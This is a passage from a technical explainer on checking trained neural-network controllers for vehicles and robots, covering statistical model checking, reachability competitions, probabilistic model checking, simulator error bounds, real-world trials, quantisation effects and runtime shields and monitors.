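| B4 | 3 | 2 × 20 | 5 s | 2 s |
| B4 | 3 | 3 × 100 | 27 s | 5 s |
| B5 | 3 | 3 × 100 | 38 s | 7 s |
| B5 | 3 | 4 × 200 | 157 s | 49 s |
| Tora | 4 | 3 × 20 | 45 s | 30 s |
| Tora | 4 | 4 × 100 | did not finish | 53 s |

Whenever Polar finished verifying both versions, the ReLU network was faster to verify. Polar took roughly two to seven times as long on the larger networks as on the smaller ones, and sometimes did not finish. Width and depth changed together, so the table cannot separate their effects. Tian and colleagues also observed that results can differ greatly between networks that differ only in their weights, so a single pair of times is weak evidence about two architectures.

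### Controllers designed or trained for proof

Tian and colleagues then designed a controller that is easy to verify. It divides the state space into boxes. The network reads which box the current state lies in and outputs coefficients b, c₁, …, cₙ. The action is

a = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are the state variables. After training, the engineer queries the network once for every box and gives the verifier a table of linear formulas instead of a network. Extracting the table took less than 0.05 seconds. The network's size then hardly matters: on B5, verification took 3.24 seconds for a version with three layers of 100 tanh neurons and 3.29 seconds for one with four layers of 200.

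They report that this makes verification up to 438 times faster. That figure comes from the largest tanh network on B5, which the tool Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 seconds to verify on one core. Polar took 157 seconds, so the speedup over Polar was about 48 times. Returns during training were similar to those of ordinary networks, and training took 6% to 30% longer on the four tasks with times in the main text.

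The number of boxes matters when judging the speed-up. B1 and a quadrotor task with 12 state variables each needed only one box to reach the required reward, so the resulting controller is a single linear formula for each control signal. It makes sense to try a linear controller before spending the effort to verify a network. On Racetrack, however, linear controllers had the lowest success rates, and the design would need changes there because it produces continuous actions.

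The training method can also make an ordinary network easier to verify. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes two controllers for a robot that must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Both have two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning. For the other, the training program treated each state as a small set of possible states and adjusted the weights for the whole set.

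| Verification tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |

The 180-fold difference for CORA comes from only one pair of networks, but it is far larger than any effect of size in Polar's times. An engineer who times a verifier on one network per architecture may therefore mostly be measuring the effect of training. Giving every candidate the same verification-friendly training would make the comparison fairer.

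Pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, might also help. Removing a whole neuron removes its two cases, but removing single weights leaves the number of ReLUs unchanged. The pruned network is a new candidate, so SMC should check that it still performs well before anyone spends hours on a proof.

### Selecting among trained networks by proof

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used proofs to choose among 780 networks for the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. Each network receives seven laser distances and the direction and distance of the target. It has two layers of 16 ReLU neurons and chooses whether to move forward, turn left or turn right.

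Amir and colleagues trained the networks with three methods: DDQN, a form of deep Q-learning; Reinforce, which trains the policy network directly; and PPO. For each method, they used 52 seeds and saved five networks per seed at different stages of training. All 780 networks had succeeded in at least 96% of episodes during training, so their success rates were little help in choosing among them.

They checked six requirements on every network, for a total of 4,680 queries. Three rule out driving into a nearby obstacle when a turn would be safe, and the other three rule out turning on the spot forever.

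| Violation found | DDQN (of 260) | Reinforce (of 260) | PPO (of 260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits an obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Hits an obstacle slightly to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Hits an obstacle slightly to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternates left and right forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Keeps turning left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Keeps turning right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Only 28 networks passed all three collision checks, and only two, both trained with PPO, passed all six requirements. To choose between the two, Amir and colleagues computed how close an obstacle straight ahead could be while each network would still safely move forward. One network needed twice as much distance as the other, which would tend to send the robot on longer routes.

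Each collision query involves one decision and usually took seconds. A full circle takes twelve turns of 30°, so each full-circle query links twelve copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total, and usually ran for hours. About 10% of all queries reached the 12-hour limit. All of these were full-circle queries, so the last two rows of the table may understate the number of violations.

The sensor layout made the multi-step queries possible. The laser beams are 30° apart, the same angle as one turn, so after a turn six of the seven readings shift by one position and only one is new. This let the verifier link successive decisions without a map of the room.

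A network with a 96% training success rate can still fail the proof, because a single bad combination of sensor readings is enough to violate a requirement. The robot may meet that combination very rarely, and some combinations might never occur in a real room. Amir and colleagues reproduced failures on a physical robot, so at least some of the violations were real. But the violation counts do not measure how often each network would crash, and one rejected network could have more violations than another yet crash less often. If the project has to accept a network that fails the proof, SMC can estimate how often it would crash.

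A search that follows the network's gradients towards a bad input takes less computation, and it found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations. Running such a search first would reject many bad networks quickly, but it cannot prove that a network is safe.

Networks sometimes lost a property when they were trained for longer. For the two full-circle requirements, this happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. The last network saved may therefore fail a proof that an earlier one from the same seed would pass.

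This study used only one architecture, so its results concern trained weights and training methods and cannot show whether a wider or deeper network would have passed more often. The same procedure could compare architectures by their pass rates. With this architecture and PPO, only 2 of 260 saved networks passed.

### Exact probabilities for every reachable state

On a slippery road, even the best controller may crash after enough slips, so a proof that it never crashes is often impossible. Probabilistic model checking gives the probability of a crash instead. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, connect trained networks to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The tool builds the Markov chain as follows:

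1. Start in the initial state and ask the network for its action.
2. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
3. Repeat this for each new state until there are no more.
4. Let Storm compute the probability of the requirement.

On the small track in the earlier illustration, the bold controller passes through only three driving states before it succeeds or crashes, so the exact calculation takes far less work than simulating thousands of runs.

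Gross and Spieker extended the method to controllers that choose actions at random. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a|s) · T(s, a)(s′)

where the sum runs over all actions. If the controller picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, this contributes 0.06.

Their results show why the check must use the controller in the form in which it will run. In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall under falling objects, the collision probability was 0 when the network always took its preferred action and 1 when it drew actions at random from the trained policy. The random version also reached 40,960 states instead of 8,192 and took 22 minutes to check instead of two and a half.

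The network's size affects checking time much less than the number of states and transitions does. The Crazy Climber network had two layers of 1,024 neurons. A network with two layers of 64, for a game of avoiding moving obstacles, also took 22 minutes because its chain had 892,165 transitions. Gros and colleagues measured 1 to 4 milliseconds per network call on Racetrack. At that rate, the calls for a million reachable states would take 17 to 67 minutes, and those for 150 million would take between two days and a week.

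Building only the reachable states helps when the controller visits a small part of the model. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of blood-platelet stocks, gives this as a main advantage of the method. A related study of bridge maintenance, also titled *COOL-MC* (2026), includes a function that converts each state into the network's observation.

The translation can also keep the model file small. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) numbers the states and looks up their features when it queries the network. Writing out all 47 clinical features of every state would have produced files of several gigabytes, which exhaust the memory before the model can load.

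The method requires discrete states and actions. For continuous states, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies it to boxes of states, each defined by an interval for every state variable. Each box is divided into parts so that the network takes a single action within each part. Because the true state could lie in any part, the boxes form an MDP in which the choice of part is nondeterministic.

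The highest failure probability in this MDP is an upper bound for every starting state in the box. Bacci and Parker apply the method to cart-pole and pendulum controllers whose actions sometimes fail. The method covers a fixed number of steps. Smaller boxes tighten the bound but increase the number of states.

### What current tools can prove

An annual competition, ARCH-COMP, runs reachability tools on a common set of neural controllers. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe five tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. The first four took part again in 2026, on the same 12 benchmarks. Some of the 2026 results were:

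| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | All four tools verified it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Simple car driving to a goal | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | Three tools verified it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | CORA took 33 s and CROWN-Reach 58 min; JuliaReach gave no verdict |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | No tool verified it |

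CORA's quadrotor result also shows that the tools have improved. In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that two tools could not verify more than two steps of a quadrotor task within two hours, while verification of their own piecewise-linear controller reached 15 steps in 1,054 seconds. The trained controllers differ, so the times are not directly comparable, but using an ordinary network no longer rules out such a proof.

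The docking controller must keep its speed below a limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. According to both competition reports, this nonlinear requirement is the reason for the lack of a proof. Simulations suggest that the controller is correct, and JuliaReach could prove it when the range of initial velocities was halved.

Frequent decisions also make exhaustive checking harder. The cart-pole controller makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and CORA verified it only after shrinking every side of the starting box to 40% of its original length, leaving about 2.6% of the volume.

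Progress on this set has slowed. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, the returning tools verified only one more case in 2025 than in 2024. Sasaki and colleagues found the set of solved cases essentially unchanged in 2026, though JuliaReach became much faster on several tasks. All the networks in both years had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. These limits reflect the chosen tasks, and some tools may handle larger networks.

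A verified result can cover only a very small region. In a task that controls a rigid body's orientation, the starting box is 0.01 wide in each of six variables. Covering a range of 1 in every variable would take 10¹² such boxes.

The result also depends on when the controller acts. Immrax models the network as updating its output continuously, while the other tools hold each output until the next decision. For one pendulum task, immrax found a violation with continuous updates, but three other tools proved the controller correct with held outputs. The engineer should check the controller with the timing that the finished product will use.

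CORA searches random simulations for failures before it attempts a proof, and an engineer can search the existing SMC results in the same way. Racetrack has finitely many states, so probabilistic model checking can give the exact crash probability of a large network almost as easily as that of a small one. The advantage of the 2 × 32 design then matters only for proofs about single decisions. A drone with continuous states requires reachability analysis, which may finish only if the network is small.

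Every candidate should get the same time limit, and the engineer should record "no verdict" separately from "violated".

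## What the selected controller is still not guaranteed to do

Suppose the search selects a network that reached the goal safely within 200 steps in 97% of 18,445 simulated runs. Its success probability then lies within 0.01 of 0.97 at 95% confidence. This result holds only for the simulator, the distribution of starting states and disturbances, the weights and the requirement used in those runs. All four may differ for the finished vehicle, and more simulated runs would not reduce the resulting error.

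### When the simulator is wrong

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. If the real vehicle slips with probability 0.2005 and the simulated one with probability 0.2, the distributions of the next state differ by at most 0.0005 in total variation.

Suppose the simulator and the world differ by at most d in total variation at every step, whatever the state and action. The probability of any requirement over T steps then differs by at most

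1 − (1 − d)^T

To see why, imagine the simulated and the real vehicle driving side by side:

1. Both start in the same state, so the controller picks the same action for both.
2. One random number u between 0 and 1 decides both next states. The simulated vehicle slips if u is below 0.2, and the real one if u is below 0.2005. They part only if u falls between these values, which has probability 0.0005. For any two distributions at most d apart, some joint draw makes the results agree with probability at least 1 − d.
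3. While the vehicles agree, the first two steps apply again. They agree for all T steps with probability at least (1 − d)^T.
4. Two identical runs either both meet the requirement or both violate it. Only the remaining runs can make a difference, and their probability is at most 1 − (1 − d)^T.

| Difference per step, d | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
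| 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.394 |
| 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.633 | 0.993 |

With d = 0.0005 and 200 steps, the model error can reach 0.095, far above the sampling error of 0.01, so the selected network's real success probability could be as low as 0.865. Keeping the model error below 0.01 requires a d of at most 0.00005. This is hard to establish, because even measuring a slip probability of 20% to within 0.0005 takes about 2.5 million recorded steps on the real track.

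*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the same bound and extends it to models whose states behave alike but need not be the same. It also shows that no smaller bound holds in general, using an example that amounts to a model that leaves out a fault. If the fault occurs with probability d at each step, it occurs within T steps with probability exactly 1 − (1 − d)^T.

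Most errors change the success probability by less than the bound allows. On the small track in the earlier illustration, the careful controller succeeds with probability 0.954 when the slip probability is 20%. Raising the slip probability to 21% lowers the success probability by only 0.005, while the bound allows a change of 0.049 over the controller's five steps. Similarly, in Bian and Abate's weather example, the bound allows an error of 0.003 and the actual error is 0.0004.

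For a known uncertainty, such as how often the vehicle slips, it is therefore better to repeat the check at several values. The careful controller succeeds with probability 0.975 if the vehicle slips 15% of the time, and 0.926 if it slips 25% of the time. The general bound is more useful as a warning about errors that nobody has thought to test.

It is also of little use for many robots. Suppose a simulator without random noise puts a drone at a height of 1.000 metres when the real drone is at 1.001 metres. The two distributions do not overlap, so d is 1, even though an error of 1 mm hardly matters. Such systems need a bound on the distance between predicted and actual states.

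Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compute a bound of this kind. For each state and action, it limits how far a simple model's prediction can be from the average next state in a detailed simulator. They run the detailed simulator repeatedly from many sampled states and fit a function that lies above all the observed differences. They then add margins for the states between the samples and for the limited number of repeats. Randomness matters here, since a simulated robot using a controller from an earlier method that ignored it collided in 44 of 1,000 runs.

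The stated confidence seems too high. The proof limits the chance of a mistake at a single state-action pair, but the bound must hold at all the sampled pairs at once. With 1,000 pairs, the same overall confidence could take up to 1,000 times as many repeats per pair. The guarantee also covers only the detailed simulator, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume is close to reality.

### Controllers that exploit the simulator's mistakes

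A search makes the effect of model error worse, because it can favour the candidate that benefits most from the error. For example, earlier versions of Racetrack let a fast vehicle jump over some walls. Suppose three of 60 networks have learned to do this and succeed in 99% of simulated runs, while the other 57 succeed in 95% to 97%. The search will pick one of those three, and the vehicle it controls will hit the wall on a real track.

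Fresh runs correct the selection bias that comes from sampling, but not errors in the simulator. A network that scores 99% by exploiting a simulator error will score about 99% again, because the fresh runs come from the same simulator. A larger search is more likely to contain such a network. The engineer can watch recordings of the best candidates and run the finalists in a second simulator that shares as little code as possible with the first.

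Curcio and colleagues took that second step with their quadrotor. Two early networks had passed SMC in the training simulator, with at most a 1% chance of a violation at 99% confidence. Neither completed a course of waypoints in the manufacturer's more detailed simulator. Model error could be the cause, but the early check also covered only a small region of starting states, and the course may have taken the drone outside it.

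### Adding real trials

Only measurements on the real system can show how large the remaining gap is. Because real trials are expensive, recent methods combine a few of them with many simulated runs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair each real trial with a simulated run from the same initial conditions. If Y is the result of the real trial and F the result of the simulated one, the estimate of the real success probability is

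(mean of F over all simulated runs) + (mean of Y − F over the pairs)

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. The confidence interval is valid for any number of trials, as long as the engineer draws the test conditions at random from those the robot will meet.

Suppose the simulated robot succeeds in 95% of 10,000 runs. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 94 times and the real robot 88 times, so the estimate is 0.95 − 0.06 = 0.89. Its precision depends on how many pairs have one robot succeeding and the other failing. With 6 such pairs, the estimate is about as precise as one from 186 real trials alone. With 10, that number falls to 109, and with 12 the engineer would do better to use the 100 real trials alone.

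By using simulation, Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials for two kinds of learned controller that handle objects. They also give an example in which the gap between simulation and hardware was too large for simulation to help.

*Sim2Val* (2025) reports a much larger reduction in real scenes for self-driving cars. For one measure, the closest distance at intersections, 138 pairs gave as narrow an interval as 807 real scenes alone would have given. The simulator had reconstructed those scenes from driving logs, which probably helps explain why the simulated and real results agreed so closely. Racetrack would be less favourable because, although the real and simulated runs in a pair can share a starting cell, nobody can make the real vehicle slip at the same moments as the simulated one.

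Real trials also tend to leave out the most dangerous conditions. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares 98 simulated runs of a reversing turn with trials on a real vehicle. A failed turn can roll the car, so the researchers used simulation to find safe conditions and kept the real car slow. It peaked at 5.6 metres per second, compared with 12.8 in simulation. Measures of the path's shape carried over directly, but turning rates had to be corrected for speed first. The comparison exposed a defect that neither dataset revealed alone, but slow trials are still weak evidence about failures at full speed.

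### When conditions change

An estimate depends on how the simulator draws starting states and disturbances. In Curcio and colleagues' quadrotor tests, one type of controller violated a constraint in 14.6% of scenarios when starting states came from a small region and in 40.7% when they came from a larger one. If the real and simulated distributions of starting states differ by at most d₀ in total variation, the side-by-side argument gives a combined bound of 1 − (1 − d₀)(1 − d)^T.

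When the engineer knows how conditions will change, they can reweight the existing runs to estimate the new success rate. Suppose 10% of the simulated runs were on a wet road, where the controller succeeds with probability 0.80, and the rest were on a dry road, where it succeeds with probability 0.98. The average success rate in simulation is 0.962. If half of all real trips are wet, each wet run gets a weight of 5 and each dry run a weight of 0.56, and the average drops to 0.89. Reweighting cannot estimate the success rate on ice if the simulation never included ice.

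Usually nobody knows the real distribution exactly. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates such weights from a limited set of deployment runs and uses them to keep the error statements for learned temporal-logic rules valid when conditions shift. Their validity then depends on how accurate the estimated weights are.

The engineer can instead widen the tested region until the controller starts to fail, and allow it to operate only inside that region. Curcio and colleagues enlarged their verified regions by factors of 6.14 for the cart-pole and 224.04 for the quadrotor. The cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve, so if both factors refer to volume, both regions grew by about 57% per dimension.

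### Attackers and other people's choices

An estimated crash probability can be correct for random disturbances even if an attacker who chooses the sensor readings can make the controller crash every time. Suppose one in a million possible disturbances causes a crash. There is a 98% chance that 18,445 random runs will miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it in every run.

A proof can cover an attacker whose power has a known limit. Landers and Doryab describe the usual robustness requirement, in which the network must rank the same output highest for every input within a distance ε of a given one. Some verifiers also report the smallest change that violates the requirement. These results cover only a single decision, but an attacker may be able to interfere at every step. They also have the usual limits of proof tools.

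A more common problem is that a model leaves other road users' choices open, and the checker can't sample a run until someone has settled them. For example, another driver at a junction might yield, drive on or stop in the middle, and the controller would then crash with probability 0, 0.01 or 0.30 respectively.

| Assumption about the other driver | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| All three choices equally likely | 10.3% |
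| Yields 95%, drives on 4.9%, stops 0.1% of the time | 0.08% |
| Always makes the most dangerous choice | 30% |

The controller is the same in every row. Measured frequencies are the best basis if they exist, though people may drive differently once they know a machine is driving the other car.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) estimates the worst case by sampling. Once the network is fixed, only the other driver's choices remain open, and the algorithm gives lower and upper bounds on the highest crash probability those choices can cause, with a stated confidence. The algorithm must be able to choose the other driver's actions during the simulation, because otherwise an opponent could hold back the most damaging strategy during the check and use it later. Trying random strategies is simpler, but it can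 only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst strategy found.

### When the network changes

SMC tests one function from states to actions. Changing this function produces a different controller, and the old estimate does not apply to it. Curcio and colleagues restart the check whenever further training changes the weights, and the guarantee covers only the final network that passes.

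Smaller changes to how the network is stored or run can also alter the controller's decisions. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32, which cuts the Racetrack network from 23 KB to about 6 KB. Rounding the weights shifts all nine outputs slightly. Because the controller picks the largest output, its decision can change wherever the top two are close, such as 82.61 and 82.58. A different numerical library may add the same numbers in another order and round the sum differently, which causes a far smaller error but can still reverse a near-tie. Neither the statistical results nor a proof about the original weights automatically applies to the rounded ones.

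The simplest remedy is to freeze the network and then check the exact file and software that the vehicle will run. If simulation is slow, recorded runs can save work:

1. Give the new network every input from the recorded runs of the old one.
2. Count the runs in which it would have chosen a different action at least once.
3. Use this count to bound the probability g that a run contains a disagreement.

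The original and rounded controllers produce the same run until they first choose different actions, so their success probabilities differ by at most g, the probability that a run contains such a disagreement. If none of 2,995 recorded runs contains a disagreement, g is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. The test also works on existing logs from the real vehicle, without new drives. It fails for continuous actions because rounding slightly changes almost every output.

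### Missing requirements and unlimited time

A vehicle can arrive on time without crashing and still brake so hard that its cargo breaks. If no requirement covers braking, the table of results won't show the problem, however many runs are made. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) describes a US Federal Aviation Administration proposal that separates whether the specified behaviour is what people want from whether the system behaves as specified, and SMC addresses only the second question.

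Watching recorded runs is a good way to find what the specification left out. The engineer can evaluate a new requirement on the saved runs if they contain the necessary data. If those runs suggested the requirement, the final estimate should come from new runs.

A vehicle that has survived 10,000 steps may crash at the next. Ashok and colleagues point out that sampling therefore cannot settle requirements over unlimited time without some knowledge of the system. Knowing a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition can be enough.

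In Racetrack, every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.2. A vehicle may seem to circle through the same few states forever. If one of those states had an exit, the chance that the vehicle would not take it in 31 visits would be below 0.001. Once the vehicle has visited every state in the loop 31 times without leaving, the checker can count the run as never reaching the goal. If the minimum probability were 0.00001, the same confidence would take about 690,000 visits to each state.

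Some small risk usually remains at every step on a real road, so a limit on crashes per thousand hours is a more useful requirement than "never crashes".

### Shields and monitors

A shield checks each action before the vehicle carries it out and replaces any action that could lead to danger. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build one from simple linear controllers. They compute in advance which states each controller could reach under bounded noise, and look for a sequence of controllers that stays safe for a fixed number of steps. In operation, the shield computes which states the network's action could lead to. It allows the action if all of them lie in the region verified for the backup controller or in the set of starting states. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

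The proof concerns the backup controllers, so retraining or quantising the network does not invalidate it. This is a major advantage over SMC and over a proof about the network itself. Xiong and Jagannathan verified shields for systems with over 800 dimensions, whereas the largest recent competition tasks have 12 inputs.

The method needs known equations of motion, a limit that the real system's noise never exceeds, and enough computing power to check every action in time. Finding a safe sequence of controllers can also take a lot of computation. In the pendulum example, choosing among three controllers every 100 steps gives 9 possible sequences over 200 steps. Choosing every 10 steps would give about 3.5 billion, so the search has to discard most of them early.

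The backup controller should come from the safety requirement alone. Some earlier methods derived the backup controller by imitating the network. For a pendulum, a verifier proved 35 of 50 controllers derived this way safe when the network had been trained only for safety, but none of 50 when the network had also been trained to keep the pendulum swinging.

If a shield keeps overriding the network, the vehicle may never reach the goal, so the engineer should use SMC to check the network and the shield together.

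A monitor only raises an alarm. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) describes one that predicts the rest of the run and the margin by which it will meet the requirement, allowing for prediction errors measured on earlier runs. Suppose it predicts a clearance of 0.8 metres, and in 95% of earlier runs the prediction was too high by at most 0.5 metres. If conditions have not changed, the clearance will be at least 0.3 metres with a probability of about 95%. If the distribution of errors may have shifted by up to 0.02 in total variation, the monitor can keep that probability at about 95% by using the error bound that covered 97% of earlier runs.

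Someone still has to set a limit on the shift, and a cautious limit causes more false alarms. An alarm helps only if it leaves enough time to respond safely. A delivery vehicle can usually stop, but a drone in the air has to keep flying under another controller.

### Is statistical evidence enough?

DSMC only estimates how often a controller is safe, and people disagree about whether that is enough when a failure can kill. Mazouni and colleagues still list DSMC among formal verification methods, which they define by the aim of proving that a controller is safe.

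A proof, like SMC, depends on a model and a written requirement, so it has the same gaps when either is wrong. Curcio and colleagues tested a linear controller with a mathematical certificate and two networks that had passed SMC on a drone. When a large fan disturbed the air, the certified controller failed, while the networks kept the drone flying. Neither guarantee covered the fan, and one drone is little evidence, but the certificate gave no extra protection against an error in its model.

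Statistical evidence also measures how often a controller fails, which is what matters when no controller can be perfect. Xiong and Jagannathan note that a verifier may reject a good controller because of rare violations. SMC can also test networks too large and simulators too detailed for any proof tool.

The argument for accepting only proof is a good one when the tolerated failure rate is extremely low. For a limit of one in a billion, plain simulation needs about three billion runs without a failure, and the model error will probably be far larger than the limit anyway. Unlike random sampling, a proof can also cover an attacker's actions.

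If 1,000 controllers each had a failure rate exactly at the limit, about 50 would pass at a 95% confidence level. This is a weaker objection, because lowering each one's chance of passing from 5% to one in a million takes less than five times as many runs without a failure.

Existing safety standards do not settle the dispute. Tambon and colleagues found that most did not fit learned systems, because they were designed for programs whose rules people wrote. For example, the aircraft software standard DO-178C requires tests of every condition that contributes to a decision, and a trained network has no such list of conditions. At the time of their review, third parties had no method for certifying a machine-learning system. A proof about the network would not have been enough for certification, because the standards also had to cover the training data and the learning process.

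Proof and statistical estimates can cover different requirements for the same vehicle. Proof is most justified for the few requirements whose violation could kill someone, and it is more realistic to prove that a small shield meets them than to prove it for the whole network. For arrival times, energy use and minor scrapes, an estimate with a stated error is usually more informative, because some violations are acceptable.
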